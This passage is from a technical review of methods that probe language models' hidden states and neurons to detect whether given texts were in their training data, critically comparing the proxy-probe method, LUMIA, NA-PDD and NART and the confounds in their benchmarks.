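3. Run each text through the model once, without generating anything, and record the hidden states after each layer.
4. Reduce each layer's states to one vector per text, either by keeping the last token's vector or by averaging over all tokens.
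5. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the fitting texts to compute the means and deviations.
6. Fit a classifier for each layer, usually a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
7. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty by AUC on the second part.
8. Score the third part once, then score the disputed texts after treating them in exactly the same way.

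Saving one vector per text at each layer takes little storage. For 2,000 texts and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, the total is about half a gigabyte.

Rescaling matters because the size of activations varies greatly between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) probed three models for truthfulness and sentiment. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so a penalty that works for one would not work for the other. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether an AI agent has read a planted instruction, also rescales activations using statistics from only the texts used to fit the probe.

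The penalty keeps the probe from fitting noise. Without it, a linear classifier with more coordinates than fitting texts can separate those texts perfectly under almost any labelling. Sadeghi and Becker avoid iterative fitting and compute the probe's weights directly:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

For membership, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ would be the average vectors of members and non-members, Σ the covariance of the vectors within each group, and *I* the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference between the two averages. A smaller λ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same group vary a lot. In the paper's experiments, the best λ was about equal to the average variance per coordinate when detecting truthfulness, and up to ten times that when detecting sentiment. After rescaling, this is a range of roughly 1 to 10, which is a sensible starting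 point with a few hundred texts.

### Last token or average

Since attention brings in information only from earlier positions, the last token's vector $h_T$ is the only one that can draw on the whole text. The average,

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t,$$

gives every position equal weight, including early ones where the model had little context. Liu and colleagues use the last token and Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues the average. Neither group compares the two.

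Sadeghi and Becker compare probes on the last token's hidden state with probes on the average over tokens, though for properties other than whether the model has seen a text. For truthfulness, the last token reached an AUC of 0.957 to 0.969 across the three models, and averaging lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, averaging raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of these gains was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They attribute the gains to sentiment being spread over a whole review.

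A membership probe could work better on either the average of the hidden states across tokens or the last token's hidden state. If training on a text made the model slightly more familiar with all of it, averaging should help because it cancels noise from individual tokens. If training left a trace at only a few rare words, averaging dilutes it, so a change at 10 of 200 tokens shrinks twentyfold. The last token could still carry that change if the attention blocks pass it along. The average also summarizes a text's subject and vocabulary well, so it is probably the riskier choice when members and non-members differ in those respects.

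*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which probes for unsafe answers, also tries two other ways to combine tokens. One classifier scores every token, averages the scores within each 16-token window and keeps the highest average. Another learns how much weight to give each token. The window might suit a long document if the model saw only one passage of it, but the tester would have to fit such a probe on all token positions. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted a direction on last tokens and then took its maximum over every token, the AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.10.

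### Creating members with a proxy model

Liu and colleagues fine-tune their proxy model on a random half of a set of unseen texts. Their best setting puts all the member texts in one batch, so the two passes update the weights only twice.

They then run both halves through the proxy. A template puts "Here is a statement:" before each text and "Is the above statement correct? Answer:" after it. They train a logistic regression on the vector at the template's final token. To test a disputed text, they put it into the same template and run it through the original model, not the proxy. The method therefore assumes that whatever distinguishes the injected texts in the proxy also distinguishes pre-training texts in the original model.

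The random labels keep the probe from learning dates directly. Suppose that membership shifts a text's average hidden state by a vector *a*, and that being older shifts it by a vector *b*. Among the injected texts, members and non-members have the same mix of ages, apart from chance. For a probe with weights *w*, the average scores of the two groups therefore differ by $w\cdot a$, and the fitting has no reason to favour old-looking text. In a date-split test set the members are also older, so the difference becomes

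$$w\cdot a+w\cdot b.$$

Random labels leave the size and sign of $w\cdot b$ to chance rather than making it zero. This matters because Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each date-split benchmark to pick the layer and learning rate for each model. Each combination gives a different $w$, and the selection favours those in which older texts happen to score higher.

An invented example shows how much this could add. Suppose scores within each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and membership adds 0.1 at every layer. If dates had no effect, the AUC would be 0.53. If the effect of age ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 across layers, the tester will pick a layer where it is near 0.5, and the AUC there is 0.66. The remaining four-fifths of the benchmark will give a similar AUC, because its members and non-members differ in date in the same way.

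A tester can avoid this by choosing the layer using injected texts that were not used to fit the probe, and by using the date-split set only once. It is better to fix the learning rate in advance, because choosing it using injected texts would favour the value that makes the proxy memorise most.

These are the AUCs that Liu and colleagues report. "Real" and "synthetic" refer to the texts used for fitting; ChatGPT wrote the synthetic ones.

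| Test set and model | Loss | Best output score | Probe, real | Probe, synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA, Pythia-2.8B | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| WikiMIA, OPT-6.7B | 0.630 | 0.658 | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| ArxivMIA, TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 0.451 | 0.548 | 0.571 | 0.592 |
| ArxivMIA, OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.491 | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.603 |

The probe has the highest AUC in every row, but its leads are small. The test portion of WikiMIA has about 310 members and 230 non-members, for which the formula in the previous section gives a standard error of 0.025. The lead of 0.043 on Pythia is therefore suggestive, and the leads on OPT could easily be chance. ArxivMIA has 800 test texts in each group and a standard error of 0.014, so its leads of about 0.044 are more solid. Even a real lead may not reflect membership, because a classifier that reads only the text reaches 0.987 on WikiMIA. The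 probe clearly doesn't use all of the difference between the members' and non-members' texts, but a small part of it would be enough to produce an AUC of 0.70.

The ArxivMIA results also give some reason for suspicion. The probe has a higher AUC on computer science abstracts (0.64 to 0.67) than on mathematics abstracts (0.56 to 0.57). Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics is harder for models to memorise, but the vocabulary of computer science also changes faster, which could explain the difference too. With TinyLLaMA, the zlib score has an AUC of 0.380 on the computer science half. Reversing its sign would give 0.620, not far below the probe's 0.643. Something other than membership distinguishes the older abstracts from the newer ones, possibly their length.

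At a 5% false-positive rate, the probe catches about 12% of members on average, against 11.0% for the best output score, which compares the model with a smaller one. On OpenLLaMA, that score catches more members than the probe, 8.5% against 7.4%. With the probe's average rates, nearly three in ten flagged texts would be non-members in a pool split equally between members and non-members. If only one text in ten were a member, nearly four in five flagged texts would be non-members, too many for an author to base an accusation on the probe's result.

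The template accounts for much of the probe's advantage. With TinyLLaMA on ArxivMIA, the AUC was 0.543 without a template, slightly below the neighbour score's 0.548. Eight templates gave AUCs of 0.570 to 0.592, and the main results use the best of them. Liu and colleagues think a template helps the model focus on the relevant information, although the template's question is about correctness, not familiarity. A simpler explanation is that the template makes every input end in the same token. Without it, the last vector also reflects whether the text ends in a full stop, a bracket or half a word.

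The remaining experiments show how sensitive the method is to its settings:

- On ArxivMIA, the AUC rose with the size of the OpenLLaMA model, from 3 to 7 to 13 billion parameters.
- Of five sizes for the injected set, from 50 to 1,000 texts, 200 worked best. All members share one batch, so in a larger set each text has less influence on the update, which may explain the slight decline.
- Liu and colleagues also tried LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. On WikiMIA with TinyLLaMA, it lowered the AUC from 0.743 to 0.627.

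Liu and colleagues also tested whether a probe works on a kind of text it wasn't fitted on. A TinyLLaMA probe fitted on Wikipedia passages scored 0.518 on the abstracts in ArxivMIA, close to guessing. A probe fitted on abstracts scored 0.732 on the Wikipedia passages in WikiMIA, much better than the 0.571 it reached on abstracts. The choice of test set evidently mattered more than whether the probe was fitted on the same kind of text. They nonetheless recommend collecting new fitting texts for each domain.

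Liu and colleagues ran their cleanest test, which does not involve dates, on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another research group had trained with benchmark questions deliberately mixed into its data. They compared 1,000 of the included examples from each of two benchmarks with 1,000 others from the same benchmark. The probe's AUC was 0.540 for PubMedQA, whose questions the model had seen once, and 0.519 for CommonsenseQA, whose questions it had seen twice. The best output scores reached 0.530 and 0.500. With a standard error of about 0.014, the probe's PubMedQA result is probably above chance, but its CommonsenseQA result may not be. Liu and colleagues call detection at such low exposure unsatisfactory. A model sees most texts in a deduplicated corpus about this often, so these figures are a better guide to ordinary pre-training data than the 0.70 on WikiMIA.

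### Fitting on known members at every layer

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues don't need a proxy because they work with Pythia and GPT-Neo, whose training data is public. They average the activations over all tokens, without a template, and train a separate classifier on each layer. For most test sets they use 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, train the classifiers on 80% of these texts and measure the AUC on the remaining 20%. They repeat this three times with different samples and report the layer with the highest average AUC. Choosing the best layer this way raises the result somewhat by chance.

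They call their probes linear but implement them as multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks with at least one layer of units between input and output. The difference affects what a good score means. When a linear probe works, a flat boundary in the model's vector space separates the two groups of texts. A perceptron can build new features by combining coordinates, so it has more ways to pick up on subject, format or date, and to fit noise. They use dropout and early stopping to limit the fitting of noise, but neither removes real differences in subject, format or date between the texts.

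On date-split sets the scores are very high. The table puts them next to the text-only results that Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues list.

| Test set | Text only | LUMIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Project Gutenberg | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Temporal Wiki | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| Temporal arXiv | 0.756 | 0.86 |
| arXiv, one month | 0.684 | 0.93 |

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues count all five rows as improvements on earlier work, but for WikiMIA and Gutenberg the probe only matches a classifier that has no access to a model. The gaps in the last three rows are large, and simple word features can't account for them. They could come from membership, or equally from the model's much richer representation of the text, since a hidden state that represents what a paper is about also represents how recent its topic is. These probes are trained directly on date labels, which strongly favors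 the use of such clues.

The results on ArxivMIA, the collection of abstracts, support the second explanation. LUMIA reaches 0.842 on the computer science half, against 0.673 for Liu and colleagues' probe. But the members in ArxivMIA come from RedPajama, and LUMIA's best result comes from GPT-Neo 1.3B, which trained on the Pile. The Pile dates from 2020, so GPT-Neo did not train on any RedPajama abstract written later, even if ArxivMIA labels it a member. A probe that separates labeled members from non-members this well must be relying at least partly on something other than whether the model saw the text.

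The MIMIR benchmark, which draws both members and non-members from the Pile, is more informative. The table gives AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on deduplicated data. Non-members may share up to 80% of their 13-grams with the training data in the middle columns, and up to 20% of their 7-grams in the last two.

| Source | Best output score, loose filter | LUMIA, loose filter | Best output score, strict filter | LUMIA, strict filter |
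| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.677 | 0.690 |
| GitHub | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.559 | 0.580 | 0.792 | 0.980 |
| General web text | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.644 | 0.660 |
| arXiv | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.927 | 0.950 |
| Hacker News | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.604 | 0.690 |

Under the loose filter, the probe scores between 0.57 and 0.60 on every source except GitHub. With 200 test texts in each group, the standard error of a single run is 0.029. The three repetitions reduce it somewhat, but the probe leads by at most 0.035 outside GitHub and mathematics, and on Wikipedia it scores lower than the method that uses a reference model. Most of the small differences are in the same direction, so the signal may still be real, but it is weak, and choosing the best layer could account for part of it.

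GitHub is the exception, at 0.77. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues suggest that distinctive tags and variable names make code easier to identify. These would help a model recognise a file it had trained on, but they would also help a classifier that has no information about the training.

The strict filter inflates the probe's AUC even more than the loss score's. On biomedical papers, the probe's AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.98, while output scores reach at most 0.792. Because the probe is trained on labels, it can learn to detect the filter, and here it seems to have done so almost perfectly.

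LUMIA reports an average relative gain in AUC of 15.71% over earlier methods, which Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues give as 14.90% in the published version. Both averages include the gain over every earlier method, not just the best one. On mathematics problems under the strict filter, for example, LUMIA's score of 0.950 is a 129% gain over a reference-model score of 0.414, which is worse than guessing. The simple differences in AUC in the table are a better guide.

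The findings on model size are as ambiguous as the date-split scores. Larger models generally gave higher AUCs, with exceptions such as the one-month arXiv set, where Pythia's AUC fell from 0.92 at 2.8 billion parameters to 0.84 at 12 billion. Larger models memorise more, but they also represent the content of a text better, and either could raise the AUC. The smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, already reached 0.897 on WikiMIA and 0.940 on Gutenberg. On the Wikipedia portion of MIMIR, under the loose filter, all three GPT-Neo sizes scored about 0.59. If greater memorisation explained the results, the MIMIR score should also have risen with model size.

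Deduplicating the training data made detection somewhat worse on the date-split sets and made no clear difference on MIMIR. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker memorisation, but that should also make detection worse on MIMIR, unless few of the texts there had duplicates.

### LUMIA's objections to the proxy method

Among other criticisms of the proxy method, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning biases the results because the model sees texts from its pre-training data a second time. This misreads the procedure, because the texts used for fine-tuning are newer than the model or freshly generated. The disputed texts go only through the original model, which has not been fine-tuned.

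The proxy and the original model may not work alike, because fine-tuning shifts the hidden states of all texts, not just the injected ones. If the shift is the same for every text, it adds a constant to every score and leaves the AUC unchanged. A threshold chosen on the proxy would then be wrong for the original model, even though the ranking of texts was right. The tester should therefore set the threshold by running known non-members through the original model.

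A deeper difference between the two models would also make the ranking less accurate. The probe learns to recognize a text immediately after two concentrated updates, but a text from early in pre-training may have left a different kind of trace, or none. The results of 0.540 and 0.519 on questions seen once or twice suggest that little carries over. A tester could check this on a Pythia or OLMo checkpoint, where the pre-training members are known, by fitting one probe on injected texts and another on real members and comparing them on the same held-out texts.

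The group also objects that the template makes the problem easier by narrowing the search space. This isn't a flaw, because members and non-members get the same template, so it doesn't reveal the label. But Liu and colleagues chose the template by its performance on ArxivMIA, which is a problem.

LUMIA requires a list of texts known to be in the model's training data, which is harder to obtain in practice. Separating texts by date instead would train the probe to distinguish dates, a problem the proxy method avoids at least during fitting.

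### Which layer to read

Liu and colleagues picked one layer for each model and test set and did not compare depths. LUMIA compares layers and finds that the best ones for Pythia depend on the benchmark. On date-split sets, Pythia's AUC is already at its best around layers 3 to 5, and in the larger models it is also high between layers 5 and 12. On MIMIR, it peaks around layer 10 and again between layers 15 and 18. For GPT-Neo, layers 10 and 25 give notably high AUCs on both kinds of set.

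The early peak on date-split sets fits the suspicion that those probes detect dates, because the states in early layers are still close to the individual words. The later peaks are harder to interpret. Each average combines scores from the same layer number across models of very different depths, and the smallest Pythia models have only 6 and 12 layers. The average at layer 16 therefore includes only the larger models, which score higher anyway. In the GPT-Neo family, only the largest model has more than 24 layers, so the finding about layer 25 comes from that model alone.

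Dai and colleagues fitted strictly linear probes at each layer of two released models and compared them with a text-only classifier. On WikiMIA-2024-Hard, which pairs old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article, the AUC for Qwen2-7B peaked at 0.78 around layer 20 of 28, well above the text-only result. The loss score is no better than chance on this model and test set, so either the hidden states contain a trace of the training text that doesn't show in the output, or the probe is responding to newer facts that word counts don't capture. Running the same probe on a model trained on neither version of the articles would help distinguish these explanations.

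The signal was much smaller on Tülu 3's post-training data, where the two groups of texts do not differ by date. In the middle layers, the AUC reached 0.543 on the Aya prompts and 0.57 on the WildChat conversations. It rose to 0.553 and 0.605 at the second-to-last layer, then fell at the last. A tester who reads only the final layer because it is the easiest to extract could miss part of the signal. However, layer-by-layer results are unreliable with small samples. On 64 competition problems, the same researchers' probes had AUCs ranging from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers before any fine-tuning.

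For properties that models represent strongly, the exact layer matters little. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in each of their three models. From three-eighths of the depth upward, the AUC for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question varied by at most 0.04. At one-eighth of the depth, it was clearly lower, by as much as 0.29 for whether the model could answer. The layer they had chosen in advance, at about 44% of the depth, had an average AUC across the three properties within 0.004 of the best layer's.

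A layer slightly below the middle is a reasonable default when there are too few labelled texts to choose one, although nobody has shown that membership is easiest to detect there. With enough texts, it is worth plotting the probe's AUC for every layer. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so a peak at a single layer is more likely to be due to chance than a broad rise over several layers is.

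## Combining neurons and layers into one detector

A probe on one layer uses none of the activations from other layers. If training on a text left faint traces in many parts of the model, a detector that combined them could beat any single-layer probe. Two published detectors try this with neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks. A model the size of Pythia-2.8B has about 330,000 of them. NA-PDD, from Tang and colleagues, finds which neurons are active more often on members than on non-members. NART, from Tan and colleagues, compares the activation pattern of a disputed text with the patterns of labelled texts. Both groups report AUCs close to 1 on some test sets, far above what any single-layer probe has achieved on a fair test set.

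### NA-PDD: counting active neurons

For each text *x*, NA-PDD first classifies neuron *n* as active if its output $a_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold τ, and inactive otherwise. A neuron has one output per token, but $a_n(x)$ is a single number for the whole text, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code to see how it combines the outputs across tokens.

The tester then runs 100 known members and 100 known non-members through the model and records the share of each group on which the neuron is active, $f_{\text{mem}}(n)$ and $f_{\text{non}}(n)$. Many neurons respond to features common to all text and are active about equally often on both groups. The method ignores these and labels the rest:

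$$\text{member neuron: } f_{\text{mem}}(n)>\alpha f_{\text{non}}(n),\qquad \text{non-member neuron: } f_{\text{non}}(n)>\alpha f_{\text{mem}}(n).$$

For a disputed text, the detector computes the share of a layer's member neurons that the text activates, and the same share for non-member neurons. If $N^{\ell}(x)$ is the set of active neurons in layer ℓ, these shares are

$$s^{\ell}_{\text{mem}}(x)=\frac{|N^{\ell}(x)\cap N^{\ell}_{\text{mem}}|}{|N^{\ell}_{\text{mem}}|},\qquad s^{\ell}_{\text{non}}(x)=\frac{|N^{\ell}(x)\cap N^{\ell}_{\text{non}}|}{|N^{\ell}_{\text{non}}|}.$$

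It averages each share over the *K* layers with the highest value of $S_\ell=|N^{\ell}_{\text{mem}}|-|N^{\ell}_{\text{non}}|$ and divides the first average by the second:

$$R(x)=\frac{\bar s_{\text{mem}}(x)}{\bar s_{\text{non}}(x)}.$$

A text counts as a member if its ratio is above a chosen threshold. The main experiments use τ = 1.0, α = 1.5 and *K* = 10.

The table shows the arithmetic for an invented model with two layers of three neurons. The middle columns give how many of the 100 reference texts in each group activated each neuron. The last two columns give each neuron's output on two disputed texts.

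| Neuron | Layer | Members | Non-members | Label | Text X | Text Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 90 | 88 | none | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 40 | non-member | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 30 | 15 | member | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 2 | 60 | 30 | member | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| E | 2 | 45 | 25 | member | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| F | 2 | 10 | 30 | non-member | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Text X activates neurons A, C, D and F. In layer 1, these include the only member neuron and no non-member neurons, so the shares of member and non-member neurons activated are 1 and 0. In layer 2, they include one of the two member neurons and the only non-member neuron, so the shares are 0.5 and 1. Averaged over both layers, the shares are 0.75 and 0.5, and the ratio of member to non-member is 1.5. Text Y activates A, B and E, which gives averages of 0.25 and 0.5 and a ratio of 0.5. A threshold of 1 would label X a member and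 Y a non-member.

The layer score looks like a weakness in the design because it is a signed difference. A layer with 3,000 member neurons and 3,000 non-member neurons scores 0 and ranks below a layer with 200 and 100, although it probably separates the groups better. The labelling rule also looks weak because it compares ratios, which are unreliable for neurons that are seldom active. With these reference sets, a neuron that is active on 2% of both member and non-member texts has about a one-in-three chance of being labelled a member neuron, and the same chance of being labelled a non-member neuron. For a neuron that is active on half of all texts, each chance is about 0.3%. Requiring a minimum number of activations would remove much of this noise.

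An appendix to the preprint recommends different settings from those in the main text (τ = 1.5, α = 1.8 and five layers), but the choice hardly affects the results. With Pythia-2.8B and back-translated news articles, changing α from 1.2 to 2.0 moved the AUC by less than 0.004. The single best-scoring layer gave an AUC of 0.896 and the best number of layers, five, gave 0.912, so pooling layers adds little to what NA-PDD detects on that test set.

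### NA-PDD's results on rewritten text

Tang and colleagues tested the method on two date-split datasets and on CCNewsPDD, where the members are news articles and the non-members are machine-rewritten articles from the same month. The table compares the method's AUCs with those Tang's group got from Liu and colleagues' probe, and with the best score computed from output probabilities.

| Test set | Model | Best output score | Probe | NA-PDD |
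| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLLaMA-1.1B | 0.559 | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.593 |
| WikiMIA | Pythia-2.8B | 0.665 | 0.698 | 0.758 |
| WikiMIA | OPT-6.7B | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| CCNewsPDD, back-translated | Pythia-2.8B | 0.710 | 0.653 | 0.924 |
| CCNewsPDD, back-translated | OPT-6.7B | 0.766 | 0.688 | 0.921 |
| CCNewsPDD, 15% of tokens replaced | Pythia-2.8B | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.988 |
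| CCNewsPDD, 15% of tokens replaced | OPT-6.7B | 0.770 | 0.823 | 0.952 |
| CCNewsPDD, fully rewritten | Pythia-2.8B | 0.817 | 0.907 | 0.996 |
| CCNewsPDD, fully rewritten | OPT-6.7B | 0.807 | 0.901 | 0.997 |

On OPT-6.7B, the preprint's headline result is 0.997, against 0.718 for DC-PDD, a score that adjusts token probabilities for how common each token is. The zlib score and the probe both beat DC-PDD on the same texts, so the lead over the next-best method is about 0.10.

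The ArxivMIA results show no convincing lead. With 400 test texts in each group, the standard error is 0.02, larger than either margin, and Liu and colleagues' own runs of their probe reached 0.592 and 0.603 on the same two models. The WikiMIA margins are bigger, but the member and non-member reference texts there differ by date, so a neuron that responds to recent topics will be active more often on non-members and get the non-member label. A classifier given only the text separated WikiMIA almost perfectly, so a detector could reach an AUC of 0.758 there without picking up any trace of training.

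NA-PDD is far ahead only on CCNewsPDD, and several things suggest that it detects the rewriting. Its reference texts are 100 original articles and 100 rewritten ones, so it labels neurons by the same difference between original and rewritten text that confounds the test. Liu and colleagues' probe learns from randomly split injected texts and is fitted without those labels, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven.

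Output scores also do suspiciously well on this benchmark. The plain loss has an AUC of 0.757 for Pythia-2.8B when the non-members have 15% of their tokens replaced. On a clean split of the Pile, Wang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.506 for the loss on a Pythia model of the same size. BERT's substitutes evidently make the articles harder to predict. Naseh and Mireshghallah saw the opposite effect with machine-written continuations, which made the non-members easier to predict. In both cases, the method of producing the non-members affects the scores.

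Pythia provides a further check because its training corpus, the Pile, has no CC-News component. Some of the original articles, though probably not all, may have reached the model through the Pile's general web pages. If NA-PDD detected membership, it should do clearly worse on Pythia than on OPT, but it does equally well or better on all three versions. Tang's group attributes Pythia's lead on the token-replacement version to a difference between "pure causal" and "standard autoregressive" language modelling, but these are two names for the same training objective.

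Research on detecting machine-written text shows that activations carry this kind of information even when membership is not at issue. *RepreGuard* (2025) distinguishes human from machine writing by the patterns each produces in the hidden states of a separate "surrogate" model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate, it reached an AUC of 0.947 and detected 81% of machine-written texts at a 1% false-positive rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) adds a learned vector to a surrogate's hidden states to widen the gap between the two kinds of text. Both methods use the surrogate only to process the text. NA-PDD could likewise be separating two kinds of text on CCNewsPDD, so its score of 0.997 is weak evidence that it can find training data.

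Tang and colleagues' November 2025 EMNLP version uses a rebuilt CCNewsPDD. The members now come from the Pile's general web portion, and the non-members are rewritten CC-News articles from 2017, with GPT-4o doing the full rewrites. The main AUC for OPT-6.7B fell from 0.997 to 0.936, compared with 0.671 for a score that measures the model against a smaller one.

The new benchmark is an improvement because its members are in Pythia's training data. But the members are general web pages and the non-members are based on news articles, so the two groups now differ in source as well as authorship, and the paper describes only the non-members as limited to 2017. The paper also states both that the CC-News articles are outside the models' known training data and that OPT's training data includes CC-News. If the second statement is right, some of the non-members are rewritten copies of texts OPT trained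 on.

An easy test that could distinguish between the explanations is to run NA-PDD, with new neuron labels, on a model whose published training data contains neither half of the benchmark. If the AUC stayed above 0.9, it would have to come from differences between the texts in the two halves.

### NART: matching activation patterns

NART (Neural Activations Reveal Training) uses the raw output of every neuron instead of a yes or no for each. It cuts a text into 128-token segments and puts each segment into a prompt that asks the model to continue or analyse it. It then records and rescales the activations in all layers at the last token of the prompt. Tan and colleagues tried three ways of summarising these activations. The sizes below are for GPT2-xl, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each.

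| Summary | What it keeps | Numbers per segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NonFE | Every neuron's value | 307,200 |
| StatFE | Minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and 50 percentiles of each layer | 2,592 |
| HistFE | Share of each layer's neurons in each of 200 value ranges | 9,600 |

StatFE and HistFE record what share of a layer's values were high, but not which neurons produced them. In the experiments they do about as well as NonFE, so whatever NART detects shows up in the overall spread of values in a layer. NA-PDD instead assumes that particular neurons respond to training data.

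The summary goes into a ResNet18, a network designed for images, which converts it into a short vector called an embedding. Tan's group trains this network on triplets. Each triplet has an anchor, a positive example with the same label as the anchor and a negative example with the other label. With $d$ for the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

$$L=\max\bigl(d(\text{anchor},\text{positive})-d(\text{anchor},\text{negative})+1,\ 0\bigr).$$

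Suppose the anchor is a member segment, with another member at distance 0.8 and a non-member at 1.1. The non-member is only 0.3 farther away, so the loss is 0.8 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.7, and training pulls the members together and pushes the non-member away. Once the distances are 0.3 and 1.6, the sum is −0.3, so the loss is 0 and the triplet no longer affects training. The constant 1 is the margin, which is how much farther away the non-member must be for the loss to reach 0. One advantage of using triplets is that a few labelled texts yield many of them. For example, 25 members and 25 non-members can form 30,000 triplets.

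To classify a disputed segment, NART finds the nearest embedding among 100 labelled segments, the support set, and copies its label. The text counts as a member if at least half of its segments get the member label. Ties therefore go to "member", which matters for short texts. If each segment of an unseen text has an independent 5% chance of a wrong label, a text of two segments has a 9.8% chance of being wrongly classified as a member, and a text of four has a 1.4% chance. This procedure outputs only yes or no, but calculating an AUC requires a graded score. Tan's group does not specify which score it used, so someone repeating the work would have to choose one.

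### NART on texts injected by fine-tuning

The main experiments use the three sets of new texts described earlier, WikiTection, NewsTection and ArXivTection. The group fine-tuned seven models for three or four passes over some of the texts and used others from the same set as non-members. For each test it drew 1,000 of each and kept a quarter for testing. Across all models, sets and summaries, the AUC was between 0.965 and 0.999. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

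| Detector | WikiTection | NewsTection | ArXivTection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.528 |
| Min-K% | 0.684 | 0.686 | 0.601 |
| Neighbour score | 0.638 | 0.752 | 0.715 |
| Liu and colleagues' probe | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.791 |
| NART, all neurons | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.994 |

Unlike the CCNewsPDD results, these come from a random split. Three blind baselines, modelled on those of Das and colleagues, had AUCs between 0.489 and 0.526 on the three sets, so dates and vocabulary do not explain the scores.

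Independent work makes it plausible that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace in a model's activations. *Fresh in Memory* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets about named entities, one after another. The average activations for the six datasets lay on a straight line in the order of training, and linear probes distinguished early from late entities with about 90% accuracy, including entities the probes had not been fitted on. This shows that recent training can shift activations in a consistent direction, but because the experiment involved the order of whole datasets, it does not show that a model marks each individual text it trained on.

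Tan and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Paraphrase.** GPT-4o reworded both members and non-members. The AUC stayed between 0.953 and 0.997. The group infers that the activations reflect meaning more than wording.
- **Wrong labels.** With 5% of the labels wrong, the AUC was 0.939 or higher. With 20% wrong, it fell to between 0.768 and 0.946, and the share of members caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell to between 14% and 73%. Copying the label of a single neighbour makes the method sensitive to such errors.
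- **Few labels.** With 50 labelled texts from WikiTection or ArXivTection, the AUC was still at least 0.988.
- **Lower precision.** Storing the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 32, as people often do to run large models on small machines, made almost no difference.

The detector had more trouble with a kind of text that it was not fitted on.

| Fitted on | Tested on | GPT2-xl | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B |
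| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News and arXiv | Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Wikipedia and news | arXiv | 0.918 | 0.751 | 0.970 |
| Wikipedia and arXiv | News | 0.712 | 0.889 | 0.762 |

At the lowest AUC, 0.712, NART detected 21% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. The group found that including even a modest number of texts of the right kind restores performance. A novelist would therefore need novels that the suspected model is known to have trained on, which she usually can't find. She could inject other novels into a copy of the model, but NART's published tests fit and apply the detector on the same fine-tuned model. Nobody has shown that NART works on the original release after being fitted on injected texts, as Liu and colleagues' proxy method does.

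### Results that a trace of training does not easily explain

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with a faint trace spread over many layers. With LLaMA3-8B, neurons from layer 1 alone gave an AUC of 0.993 on WikiTection and 0.989 on ArXivTection. At that layer the model has combined information across positions only once, and its representation is still close to the individual words. It would be surprising if the first layer could already distinguish a Wikipedia article the model had trained on from a similar one it hadn't.

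The same single-layer test on NewsTection gave 0.507 at layer 1, 0.987 at layer 7, 0.569 at layer 18 and 0.991 at layer 25. The triplet network may have failed to train in some of the runs. Tan's group instead attributes the swings to unstable low-level features in early and middle layers, but layer 7 is an early layer and works well. Each layer also adds to a running sum, so a strong signal rarely disappears and returns.

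The position of the token also matters a surprising amount. With Mistral-7B on arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.538 at a token in the middle of the input and 0.989 at the last one. If the signal built up over the course of a text, detection should work clearly better than chance by the middle. It did for LLaMA3-8B on the same set, with an AUC of 0.993 in the middle and 0.994 at the end, but GPT2-xl had only 0.591 in the middle.

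The number of injected texts made no visible difference either. Shi and colleagues found detection harder with larger training sets, yet NART's AUC with all neurons was at least 0.979 when the fine-tuning set had 100,000 texts. The loss score's AUC stayed near 0.5 after several passes over the members. Models can carry information that their outputs do not reveal, but a gap this large between the activations and the loss needs an explanation.

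The pipeline may have treated members and non-members differently in a way that dates and word counts do not reveal, such as how it cut, padded or formatted them. Such a difference could be visible at layer 1. The paraphrase test makes a formatting difference in the original texts a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o would have removed most formatting quirks. It would not have removed a difference introduced later, when the pipeline extracted or rescaled the activations.

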